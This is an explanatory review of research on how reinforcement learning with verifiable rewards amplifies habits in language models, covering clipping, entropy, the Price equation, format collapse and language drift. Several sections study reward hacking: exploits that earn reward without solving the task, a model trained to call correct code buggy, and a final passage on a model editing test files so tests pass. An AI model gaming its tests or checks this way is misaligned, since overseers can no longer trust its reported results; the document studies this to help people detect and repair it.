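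Shao and colleagues found that random rewards usually brought little improvement, or a decline, in the other model families, Llama and OLMo2. Several of these models never wrote code, so training had no coding habit to strengthen. One OLMo2 model wrote code in 98% of its responses, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its responses in words. The same training process could therefore strengthen habits in every family but improve accuracy only where the dominant habit was useful.

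The feedback loop from Sinha and colleagues can't explain the rise of code reasoning under random rewards, because every kind of response then has an average advantage of zero, which makes $p_i a_i$ zero for all of them. That leaves chance and clipping as possible explanations. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with four different probabilities of reward, from 0.1% to 70%, and accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points each time. If chance alone decided each run, and code reasoning had a 65% probability of becoming dominant, it would do so in all four runs about one time in six, so these results are weak evidence that something other than chance favours it.

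### How clipping could favour a common habit

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping pushes the model toward a trait that earns no extra reward. Once a token's probability has moved past the 20% limit, clipping removes the pressure to move it further away but not the pressure to move it back, so the random pressures no longer cancel out.

The upper limit is a percentage of a token's starting probability. A token sampled at 2% reaches it at 2.4%, but a token sampled at 85% would reach it only at 102%, which is impossible. Clipping can therefore stop a rare token from gaining while a common one continues to rise.

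For a choice between two options, this difference is small at first and grows with the preference. The next table shows how far an option's log-odds can rise within one batch before the upper limit stops further reinforcement:

| Probabilities of the two options | Limit for the commoner option | Limit for the rarer option |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 65% and 35% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
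| 90% and 10% | None | 0.20 |

Clipping would therefore favour a habit at 90% more than a slight preference at 55%. A single batch would have to change the probability a lot to reach any of these limits.

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. One was to switch it off in the software, and the other two were to change one of two batch sizes so that each batch received only one update. Code reasoning and the average probability of the sampled tokens both rose with clipping, but showed no consistent rise without it. However, the runs with changed batch sizes made only one-eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. Further runs with clipping switched off were erratic, and some reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues therefore present the explanation as a conjecture in the original paper, though in the abstract of the 2026 revision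 they state more firmly that clipping can amplify existing habits even when rewards carry no information.

### Two limits with opposite effects

Clipping's upper and lower limits have opposite effects on entropy, which Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) examine separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Both limits mostly affect rare tokens. The upper limit lowers entropy by stopping further reinforcement of tokens whose probability has already risen a lot, while the lower limit raises entropy by stopping further suppression of tokens whose probability has already fallen a lot.

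When both limits were set at 20%, the upper one had the larger effect. Entropy fell under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, so the loss of entropy is not specific to Qwen, although the accuracy gains in the experiments by Shao and colleagues were mostly confined to Qwen models.

Park and colleagues also checked the effect with the AdamW optimiser. They made one update to Qwen2.5-3B, copied the model and the optimiser's internal state, and varied the clipping in the second update. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Only the clipping differed, so this is good evidence for the direction of each effect.

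The result depends on how concentrated the model's predictions are. Park and colleagues' proof assumes that one token dominates at each position, which is reasonable for a trained language model. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before training, the most likely token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions. In a model with random initial weights, whose predictions are nearly uniform, random rewards left entropy roughly constant. The proof doesn't cover the position where the model chooses whether to show a trait at 55%, because neither option dominates there.

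*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes that clipping explains the gains in accuracy. The researchers repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Shao and colleagues' main settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what we would expect if clipping caused the gains. They also calculated that the ordinary update term was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

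The experiments are stronger evidence than the calculation. Under random rewards, the ordinary terms point in random directions and cancel over time, while a clipping bias would keep pushing in the same direction. If that push were one-seventeenth as large as the random ones, its accumulated effect would match theirs after about 300 updates. But the calculation shows only that the push is at most that large, so it may be much weaker.

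Chen and colleagues did find a clear effect on entropy, which fell with clipping and rose without it. The rise occurs even though random updates have no preferred direction, because equal steps up and down in log-odds change entropy by different amounts. At a trait rate of 90%, the entropy of the choice is 0.325 nats. A step of 0.5 up in log-odds lowers it to 0.236 and an equal step down raises it to 0.431, for an average of 0.333. At 55%, the entropy is 0.688 and the same two steps give a lower average of 0.659.

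According to one calculation for a choice between two options, unclipped random rewards lower entropy on average when the more common option has a probability below 82.4%, and raise it when the probability is higher. Random updates can thus turn an even choice into a moderate preference, but they tend to weaken a strong one. The basic Wright–Fisher model leaves out this weakening, so its prediction that every trait ends at 0% or 100% may not hold for a language model.

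Rad and colleagues reach a third conclusion, that clipping has no effect to first order when steps are small. With one update per batch, this is easy to see, because the current and sampled probabilities are identical when the trainer calculates the gradient. Clipping starts to matter only when earlier updates on the same batch have moved some tokens beyond the limits. The three analyses apply under different conditions and are largely compatible:

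| Result | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it (Park and colleagues) | Several updates per batch, some of which move tokens past the limits, and one dominant token at most positions |
| Random rewards raise entropy (Chen and colleagues) | No clipping, small steps and an already strong preference |
| Clipping has no first-order effect (Rad and colleagues) | Steps much smaller than the clipping range, and fresh responses for each update |

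### Other explanations for the gain in accuracy

The accuracy gains may also come from memorised test problems. Gupta and Joshi review evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark the models can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

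Memorisation probably isn't the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards improved a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, and produced early gains in QwQ-32B on harder problems. They argue that strong models benefit more because fewer of their randomly rewarded responses are wrong. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an intermediate version of OLMo-2 improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% under random rewards, even though its training prompts contained only a maths instruction and random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Random rewards can therefore improve models outside the Qwen family, though the result depends on the model and the prompt.

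Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. An explanation of the accuracy gains might also not account for the rise in code reasoning, since a model can recall a memorised answer with or without writing code. To settle whether clipping makes a habit permanent, researchers would need to measure how often the habit appears across many random seeds, with and without clipping, for the same number of updates.

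## A trait that happens to accompany correct answers

A trait can have a reward gap without causing it. Suppose half of a model's responses restate the question. Of these, 80% also check the arithmetic, compared with 20% of the other responses. Checking raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, and restating the question has no effect on it. Responses that restate the question are then correct 82% of the time and the others 58%, so the reward gap is 0.24. Training makes both habits more common, although the verifier examines neither.

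A rise of this kind can stop well short of 100%. Under the natural gradient, two kinds of response with the same average advantage keep their relative frequency, so responses that check the arithmetic stay split 80 to 20 between those that restate the question and those that don't. By the time every response includes a check, the share that restate the question has risen from 50% to 80%, and it stops there because the reward gap has closed. The share could reach 99% this way only if 99% of the checking responses restated the question from the start. However, the calculation gives each kind of response its own logit, while in a real model the two habits share parameters, so the share might end up higher or lower.

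Animal breeders also see this effect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer recount in *Trait Hitchhiking* that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959, and that within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

### The Price equation for one update

In 1970 George Price published an equation that describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues apply it to training by treating each pair of prompt and response as an individual and each update as a generation:

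$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $T$ is the trait rate, and $s$ is 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for one without it. The weight $\omega$ is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. It corresponds to biological fitness, and its average is always 1. $\Delta s$ is the change in $s$ for the same response.

The first term, selection, is positive when the update raises the probability of responses with the trait more than that of other responses. The second term, transmission, covers differences between parents and their offspring. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as restating the question.

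Take the group of eight answers to "What is 17 × 24?" from the first section, with three correct answers and four that restate the question. Suppose these eight are the only responses the model can give, each with a probability of 1/8. A natural-gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies each probability by $e^{0.1A}$, where $A$ is the advantage, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

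| Responses | Number | Advantage | Weight $\omega$ | Trait score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, restates the question | 2 | +1.29 | 1.132 | 1 |
| Correct, doesn't restate it | 1 | +1.29 | 1.132 | 0 |
| Wrong, restates the question | 2 | −0.77 | 0.921 | 1 |
| Wrong, doesn't restate it | 3 | −0.77 | 0.921 | 0 |

The covariance is the average of $\omega s$ minus the average of $\omega$ times the average of $s$. The first average is (2 × 1.132 + 2 × 0.921)/8 ≈ 0.513, and the product of the other two is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The covariance is therefore about 0.013, so the trait rate rises from 50% to 51.3%, although the verifier checked only the final number.

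The covariance also equals the variance of the trait times the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait, as Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear*. For a yes-or-no trait this becomes

$$\Delta T = p(1-p)\,(\bar\omega_1 - \bar\omega_0)$$

where $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ are the average weights of responses with and without the trait. In the example they are 1.026 and 0.974, and 0.25 times the difference is again 0.013. If no response shows the trait, the variance is zero and selection can't act on it at all.

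The covariance theorem for entropy is a special case. Entropy is the average of $-\ln\pi$, so we can use $-\ln\pi$ as the trait score. The selection term then gives the theorem's formula to first order. The transmission term is minus the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, which is negligible for small steps.

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, which follows from the definitions alone. Using it to make predictions would require further assumptions about what causes the weights. A positive covariance could therefore mean that the trait helps the model answer correctly, that it accompanies something else that helps, or that it coincided with correct answers by chance in this batch. Soubki and colleagues' definition of hitchhiking covers all three cases.

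### Following traits through training

Soubki and colleagues first simulated training with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning the reward. It also had a fixed yes-or-no trait, which they correlated with quality but left out of the reward. They varied the strength of the correlation and the trait's initial frequency, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates without clipping or a KL penalty. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The reward changed in the same way over training in every setting.

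In the simulation, the researchers could list every response and calculate both sides of the Price equation, so it necessarily reproduced the trait rates exactly. In a language model, they can only estimate the covariance from samples, so they tested sampled estimates in the simulation too. With at least 64 samples per update, the estimated total change at the end of training was within about half a percentage point of the true change. With fewer samples, the error reached 2.4 points.

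Their first language-model experiment used a hint as the accompanying trait. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered arithmetic questions with four options, and the prompt included a suggestion such as "My guess is B." Only the correct option earned the reward. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and other runs had no hints. Each run had 100 updates, each on 16 new questions with eight responses per question.

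To measure how strongly hints influenced the model, the researchers gave it 512 test questions, with two different wrong hints for each. They compared how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint recommended it with how often it chose that same option when the hint recommended another wrong one. The difference between the two rates is 0 if the model ignores hints and 1 if it always copies them.

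After training with hints that were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint. After training with 10%, 25% or no hints, the difference was close to zero. A hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information when there are four options, so selection by correlation predicts these results. The researchers set the correlation themselves and kept the questions the same, so this is good evidence that the correlation caused the habit.

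The 50% condition also shows that selection needn't lead to the best policy. Copying every hint gets about half of those training questions wrong, although doing the arithmetic could earn the full reward. Copying presumably became more common because it was right more often than this small model's other responses at the time, many of which were probably little better than guesses.

Across the six conditions, the Price estimate of the total change differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 on average over the three runs. For a trait defined by the text, only sampling can cause a mismatch, so the close fit shows that the estimates are accurate but can't confirm a theory of why the trait spread.

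### Internal features, and where the estimates fail

The second experiment tracked traits inside the model. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. They chose 15 features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base: the five most positively correlated with correct answers before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. Each feature's trait score was its highest activation anywhere in the response.

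They trained the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, for 20 updates. Only the layers after the measured one could change, which kept the transmission term at zero. Features that accompanied correct answers generally became stronger, and those that accompanied mistakes became weaker. Nearly all the change came in the first three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising well after that. The estimated and measured changes in the ten correlated features had a correlation of 0.98.

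When the researchers let every layer change, one feature declined even though it had been among those most strongly associated with correct answers. Over the first three updates, selection raised it by about 0.10 in each of three runs, but the network also came to activate it less on the same text, which lowered it by about 0.15. This second effect, called transmission, averaged 55% of the size of the total change for positively correlated features and 2% for negatively correlated ones.

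The estimates were also unreliable when the policy changed quickly. Over those first three updates, a few responses had such large weights that the effective sample size was only about 6 to 12 out of 512. For one uncorrelated feature in one run, the estimated selection was +0.009, but fresh samples gave −0.042, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero.

Two other uncorrelated features declined through selection in all three runs, by 0.04 to 0.06. These changes were smaller than those of the correlated features, but too consistent to be noise. One possible reason is that the researchers calculated the initial correlations over all prompts, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. A feature that is common on easy problems can be correlated with correct answers overall without gaining an advantage within a group. An update may also change responses that had no part in it,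 because all responses depend on the same parameters. A trait's initial correlation with reward therefore helps predict whether the trait will become more or less common, but not reliably. Soubki and colleagues likewise describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes between two existing versions of a model.

### Models whose starting mix is known

Developers rarely publish the data behind their base models, so it is usually hard to say where a preference came from. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on open data. Besides general mathematical text, they used up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable format:

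- TinyGSM, with solutions written as Python functions that always have the same name
- OpenMathInstruct1, with Python code between special tags
- OpenMathInstruct2, with solutions in ordinary language

They then trained the models on GSM8K problems with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer in any format. The verifier ran any code written in either of the two code formats.

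One model with 150 million parameters had been trained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before reinforcement learning, it used the OpenMathInstruct1 format in 62% of its responses and the TinyGSM format in 28%. Within one pass over the reinforcement learning problems, it switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format, in which it was more accurate.

The rival format's initial lead was a small obstacle. The log-odds of the TinyGSM format against its rival started at about −0.8 and had to rise to 4.6 for the TinyGSM format to reach 99%. Drawing level took only 0.8 of that 5.4 increase.

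Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The new model started with similar shares of the two formats and was again more accurate in the TinyGSM format, but this time it ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format almost exclusively. Its accuracy fell during the switch, and the researchers call the result a failure of the training.

Almost the same starting preference led to opposite outcomes. The more common format lost in one case, and the more accurate one lost in the other. A developer could not have predicted which would happen from either the initial shares or the initial accuracies.

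The accuracies may mislead because Zhao and colleagues measured them on test problems, while the rewards came from training problems. OpenMathInstruct1 was generated partly from the GSM8K training set. After eight passes over it, the model may have been more accurate on the training problems in that dataset's format than its test accuracy suggested. If so, the winning format did accompany correct answers on the problems that produced the rewards. Repetition may also have made the responses in that format more alike. Under the plain gradient, one common response gains probability faster than many rare wordings with the same combined probability. The paper tests neither explanation directly.

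Model size also changed the outcome. Trained on the same data, models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters settled on different formats:

| Solved problems in the pretraining data | 150 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Ordinary language |
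| All three sets | TinyGSM code | Ordinary language |

The larger model in the last row is the most surprising case. Ordinary language was its least common format before reinforcement learning, and the model was more accurate in the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at reaching correct answers without code. That could explain the outcome if its accuracy in ordinary language improved faster during training, because selection at each step depends on the current reward gap, not the initial one.

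Most of the small models settled on the format in which they were initially most accurate. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same tendency in arithmetic puzzles and harder maths problems. Training moved models towards the solution patterns with the highest success rates, while each pattern's success rate sometimes hardly changed. They also proved that training can converge to the best pattern in a simplified model that picks a pattern and then an answer. The exceptions in *Echo Chamber* suggest that real training doesn't always reach the best pattern.

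### How the KL penalty and the algorithm matter

The runs described so far used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and removing the penalty gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues also tried a coefficient of 0.01 on the small model trained on all three sets. Most of its responses still ended up in the TinyGSM format, but some stayed in ordinary language. Its accuracy with a single attempt was about the same as with the weaker penalty, but the share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts held steady instead of declining slightly.

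In theory, both coefficients should have preserved much more variety. With right-or-wrong rewards and a penalty this small, the ideal policy uses each format in proportion to its initial share times its accuracy. If the TinyGSM format had been twice as accurate as its rival in the 62-to-28 case, the ideal split would have been about 47% TinyGSM to 53% rival. The objective therefore can't explain why the policy settled on one format. The stronger penalty barely changes the ideal policy, so it probably preserved some variety by slowing the move towards a single format.

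The same coefficient had less effect in GRPO, where one format became dominant even at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to where they applied the penalty, since they subtracted it from the reward in PPO but added it to the loss in GRPO. GRPO was also less stable. In one run, the model seemed about to settle on ordinary language, then switched to TinyGSM code, and its accuracy collapsed briefly before recovering.

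A third method, expert iteration, produced only a mild preference. It collects correct responses, removes duplicates and fine-tunes the original model on what is left. Each later round collects responses from the latest model but again fine-tunes the original. Zhao and colleagues think this restart explains the slower change. Removing duplicates may also help, because a response the model gave 20 times then counts the same as one it gave once. Expert iteration kept more variety than PPO but was less accurate.

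Reinforcement learning also made details within a format more consistent. A model trained only on TinyGSM before reinforcement learning wrote Python functions that began with a comment repeating the question, in either single or double quotation marks. During reinforcement learning, it went from mixing the two to using one consistently. The type of quotation mark can't affect what the function calculates, so the chosen style either accompanied something useful or became fixed by chance.

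### When the starting mix isn't the whole story

A trait can also become more common because it suits more of the training problems. *Echo Chamber* counts formats over a whole test set, so its counts can't reveal this. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models that knew two styles of reasoning on two types of problem, and the models learned to match the style to the problem. When 50%, 75% or 90% of the problems were of the first type, the share of responses in the corresponding style ended close to that percentage, and accuracy was nearly perfect.

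Some strategies that spread during training are barely present at the start. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) studied a controlled task in which a model could combine several simple steps into one. The base model already had the simple steps and short chains of them, and reinforcement learning combined these into larger operations. The strategies that eventually won out would therefore have been missing from a list of the base model's complete strategies. When pretraining put too little emphasis on the simple steps, the larger operations never appeared reliably.

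### Formatting features and language drift

Formatting is one of the first things to change in ordinary models too. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems and used one sparse autoencoder to compare 13 versions of the model from the same run. About ten features accounted for most of the change. Features that marked arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps grew stronger, while those that marked connecting text and the people, objects and units in the problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps, when entropy usually falls fastest.

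One of these features, a special wrapper around the answer, directly helped responses earn credit because the grader's strict score required it. The share of responses with the wrapper rose from 9% to 53%. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy that ignored the wrapper changed much less. Step breaks and formula markers may have grown stronger only because they tended to appear with the wrapper.

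An experiment by Du and colleagues supports this reading. When they artificially activated the strengthened features in the original model, 60% of its responses had the wrapper and strict accuracy was 19.2%. They activated the features as a set, so the test can't distinguish the features that helped from those that were merely strengthened alongside them. Over a further 2,000 training steps, accuracy ignoring the wrapper rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so reasoning also improved, but more slowly than formatting.

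Changes in the wording of the reasoning are harder to explain by a stable link with correct answers. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied how far a model's written reasoning drifts from normal human language. They proved that a reward for the final answer sets no limit on this drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning on example solutions does. The proof shows only that drift is possible, so they also trained three small models on GSM8K with both methods, using five random seeds for each.

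Sullivan and Koller measured legibility by giving other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asking them to guess the final answer. The reasoning of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B was less legible after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and the researchers conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour.

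The Price equation offers a possible explanation. Llama's initial accuracy under the training reward was 2%. If every problem were equally hard, 93% of the groups of eight with any correct response would have exactly one. That response gets an advantage of +2.65, which applies to every odd phrase in it. With so few successes, a phrase can appear in correct answers by accident and be strongly reinforced before other successes cancel the effect.

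Accidents of this kind should differ from run to run, and the results for two of the three small models tested fit that prediction. Llama and Gemma models trained by RLVR with different seeds were worse at following one another's reasoning than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Qwen showed the opposite. The experiments used only one dataset, and supervised fine-tuning may itself have made the reasoning clearer, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, repeating a run with a new seed may fix a different turn of phrase.

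## How a tilt in a few examples spreads to other prompts and later models

The calculations so far mostly treated each prompt separately. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so reinforcing a habit on one prompt can make it more common on thousands of others, including prompts that never appear in training. If developers then use the model's responses to train its successor, the successor may start out with the habit too.

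### How an update on one prompt moves another

Let $x_j$ be the log-odds of a trait on prompt $j$. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta x_j$, lists how much each of the model's parameters affects those log-odds. An update on prompt $i$ moves the parameters along the gradient for prompt $i$, so its effect on prompt $j$ depends on how far the two gradients point the same way. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the change to first order. Apart from a constant factor, it is

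$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i\,\left(\nabla_\theta x_i \cdot \nabla_\theta x_j\right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the push on the trait from the group of responses to prompt $i$. The dot product measures the overlap of the two gradients. If the overlap is zero, training on one prompt doesn't change the trait on the other. The coupling is the overlap divided by a prompt's overlap with itself. At a coupling of 1, an update on one prompt moves the trait as far on the other prompt as on its own.

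On average, training on a prompt pushes the model toward or away from a trait only if the trait affects the reward on that prompt and the model still produces responses both with and without it. But the push can change the model's behaviour on any prompt. Where the trait makes no difference to the reward, training on that prompt does not, on average, counteract pushes from other prompts.

Suppose a training set has 100 prompts, and the model restates the question in 55% of its responses to each. On five of the prompts, restating the question earns a bonus. On the other 95, it has no effect on the reward. If every pair of prompts has coupling $c$, the log-odds on each of the five rise in proportion to $1+4c$, and those on each of the 95 in proportion to $5c$. By the time the five prompts reach a trait rate of 99%, the others have reached these rates:

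| Coupling between prompts | Trait rate on the 95 prompts without a bonus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

Even a weak coupling carries the trait a long way, because each of the 95 prompts receives all five pushes.

Real models can have much higher couplings than these. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with 3 billion parameters to judge whether a statement follows from a set of logical rules. Before reinforcement learning, the coupling between puzzles where the statement follows and puzzles where it doesn't was 1.03. Training the model to give one verdict on the first kind of puzzle therefore moved its verdict on the other kind about as much.

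They also showed the effect by removing some of the prompts in an experiment where a coding model judged whether Python functions were correct. The model could answer "correct", which always earned a fixed reward, or "buggy" with an example input, which earned a larger reward if the function failed on that input. On buggy functions, answering "buggy" earned 25% more reward on average, so training on those functions alone should have made that answer more common.

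When half the training functions were correct, the model called only 26% of buggy functions buggy after 10 steps. When the researchers trained only on buggy functions, it called 92% of them buggy. But the habit of calling functions buggy then spread to correct ones. By step 30, the model called none of them correct, although it had recognised 80% of them before training. The researchers did only one run with buggy functions alone, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

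The correct functions stop mattering once the model has learned them. Their groups become unanimous and give no more push. Bottman and Oblomkov express this as a condition. The habit of reporting bugs grows when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

The left-hand side compares the average reward for reporting a bug with the reward $b$ for answering "correct". Reporting a bug is rewarded with $r$ when the example works, which happens with probability $\tilde{p}$, averaged over functions on which the model still gives both answers. The term $\kappa$ is the push from the correct functions relative to that from the buggy ones, multiplied by the coupling. Calculated from gradients measured before training, the reward for reporting a bug would have to be about 2.1 times the reward for answering "correct" for the habit to grow from the start. As $\kappa$ falls during training, a smaller reward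 advantage is enough. This matches the puzzle task, where runs with a small advantage lost some accuracy on the affected puzzles at first and then recovered it.

Rewarding a habit too heavily also makes it spread to prompts where it is wrong. When reporting a bug earned twice as much reward on average, two coding models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct functions after 100 steps. When it earned three times as much, they recognised only 45% and 52%.

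### When other prompts strengthen an exploit, and when they weaken it

An exploit is a response that earns the reward without solving the task. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how an exploit's growth depends on the number of prompts where it works. They trained a tiny transformer (about 100,000 parameters) on 64 multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of each one exactly.

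For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. In some runs, each wrong answer worked on a single problem. In others, groups of problems shared one, up to a single wrong answer that worked on all 64. The verifier's error rate was the same throughout. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. The following table shows how many percentage points that share rose or fell during training, averaged over ten runs:

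| Training method | Each wrong answer works on one problem | One wrong answer works on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10 | +3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −10 | +60 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | +21 | +87 |
| GRPO, learning rate 0.001 | −10 | +62 |
| Plain gradient steps, learning rate 0.3 | −8 | +87 |

The widely accepted exploit did better than the narrow ones in every row. Whether an exploit became more or less common in absolute terms also depended on the learning rate. At an Adam learning rate of 0.01, even exploits that worked on only one problem became more common.

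Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network to test whether shared parameters caused the difference. The number of problems with an accepted wrong answer then had almost no effect. When one wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by 9 points, and the copies ended with 95.9% accuracy.

The reason lies in the advantages. Let $V$ be the model's pass rate, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same on every prompt. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the exploit has an advantage of $1-V$ on prompts that accept it and $-V$ on prompts that reject it. Each prompt's influence also depends on how often the model tries the exploit there and how strongly the prompts are coupled. Multiplying these two quantities gives a weight $w_{x'}$ for each prompt $x'$.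 The total push is then proportional to

$$\sum_{x'} w_{x'}\,\big(r_{x'} - V\big) = W\,\big(u_{\text{eff}} - V\big)$$

Here $r_{x'}$ is 1 if the exploit works on prompt $x'$ and 0 if it doesn't, $W$ is the sum of the weights, and $u_{\text{eff}}$ is the share of $W$ on prompts where the exploit works. If the weights are positive, the combined push raises the exploit's probability when $u_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds the pass rate.

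Suppose an exploit passes on two of ten equally coupled prompts, and the model tries it in 6% of its responses to each of those two and 1% of its responses to each of the other eight. The two prompts then account for 12 of the 20 percentage points, so $u_{\text{eff}}$ is 60%. The exploit becomes more common while the model's pass rate is below 60% and less common once it is above, so it can grow early in training and decline later as the model improves. If the model tried the exploit equally often on every prompt, the threshold would be only 20%.

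An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this account. They prepared a starting model that gave the same wrong answer about equally often on all 64 problems, and varied only the problems on which that answer earned a reward. Training on the other problems strongly discouraged the answer. Whenever the answer went unrewarded on at least one problem, shared training suppressed it more than separate training did.

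The condition is only a rough guide, though, because it covers the effect of the same answer on different prompts, and other effects of shared parameters were about as large. The corresponding formula predicted the direction of the cross-prompt effect in 93% of averaged measurements but only 70% of measurements for individual prompts. Real exploits are also rarely the same string every time, and Li and colleagues have not tested the condition on a large language model.

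The result is still useful to anyone repairing a verifier. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers per problem, one shared by all problems and one different for each. Removing the shared answer led to a final accuracy of 98.7%, compared with 90.9% for removing the 64 separate ones, although both repairs fixed the same number of errors. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

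A harmless trait should spread more easily than an exploit. Training makes an exploit less likely on prompts where the verifier rejects it, but a trait the verifier ignores is never rejected. If such a trait were correlated with correct answers on a few prompts, training on other prompts would not counteract its spread unless it lowered accuracy there.

### A preference shared by many problems

Collapse can also depend on the number of training problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyses a training method that uses no reference answers and rewards responses that agree with the model's own majority vote. In earlier experiments, this method was stable with up to 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In the worst cases, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything.

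In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers and its log-odds are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ belongs to one problem, $v$ is shared by all of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the coupling. At first, the model slightly favours one answer on half the problems and the other answer on the rest, so their effects on $v$ cancel. Sampling noise then creates a small imbalance. While neither answer is strongly favoured on the individual problems, majority voting amplifies this imbalance, and $v$ begins to raise the probability of the same answer on every problem.

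Whether they all end up with the same answer depends on a race. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, so a larger training set makes individual problems slower to settle. The shared parameter receives the signal from every problem and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. A larger training set therefore gives it more time to take over. The critical number of problems is roughly

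$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance and $G$ is larger when the problems start out less certain. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and initial preferences of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. With three responses per problem, a shared push grows only while the preferred answer has a probability below about 79%, so a preference of 55% would be vulnerable.

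Coupling between problems can also protect against collapse. If becoming more certain on one problem also makes the model more certain of its existing answers to others, its answers settle sooner. In the simplest theoretical model of training, a strong enough effect of this kind prevents collapse however many problems there are.

Ding tested the theory with a small transformer that compared the sums of two sets of digits. The model never collapsed when it was built so that no parameter could push all answers the same way. When Ding added such a parameter back, collapse returned and became more frequent as the coupling grew stronger. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but forecasts from the initial gradients were poor, partly because the couplings changed during training. The best method was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

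These thresholds don't carry over to RLVR, because a verifier doesn't reward an answer for being popular. But the difference between shared and separate parameters still applies. If a trait earns slightly more reward on every prompt, the small updates from all the prompts add up in a shared parameter, while a parameter that affects only one prompt is updated by that prompt alone.

### An exploit planted by 1.2% of the examples

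Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on example solutions written by a stronger one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a few bad examples at this stage can have large effects later. In the study, the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and returns both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem or by changing the files so that the test passes. The researchers separately checked whether each expression solved the original problem, but didn't use this result in training.

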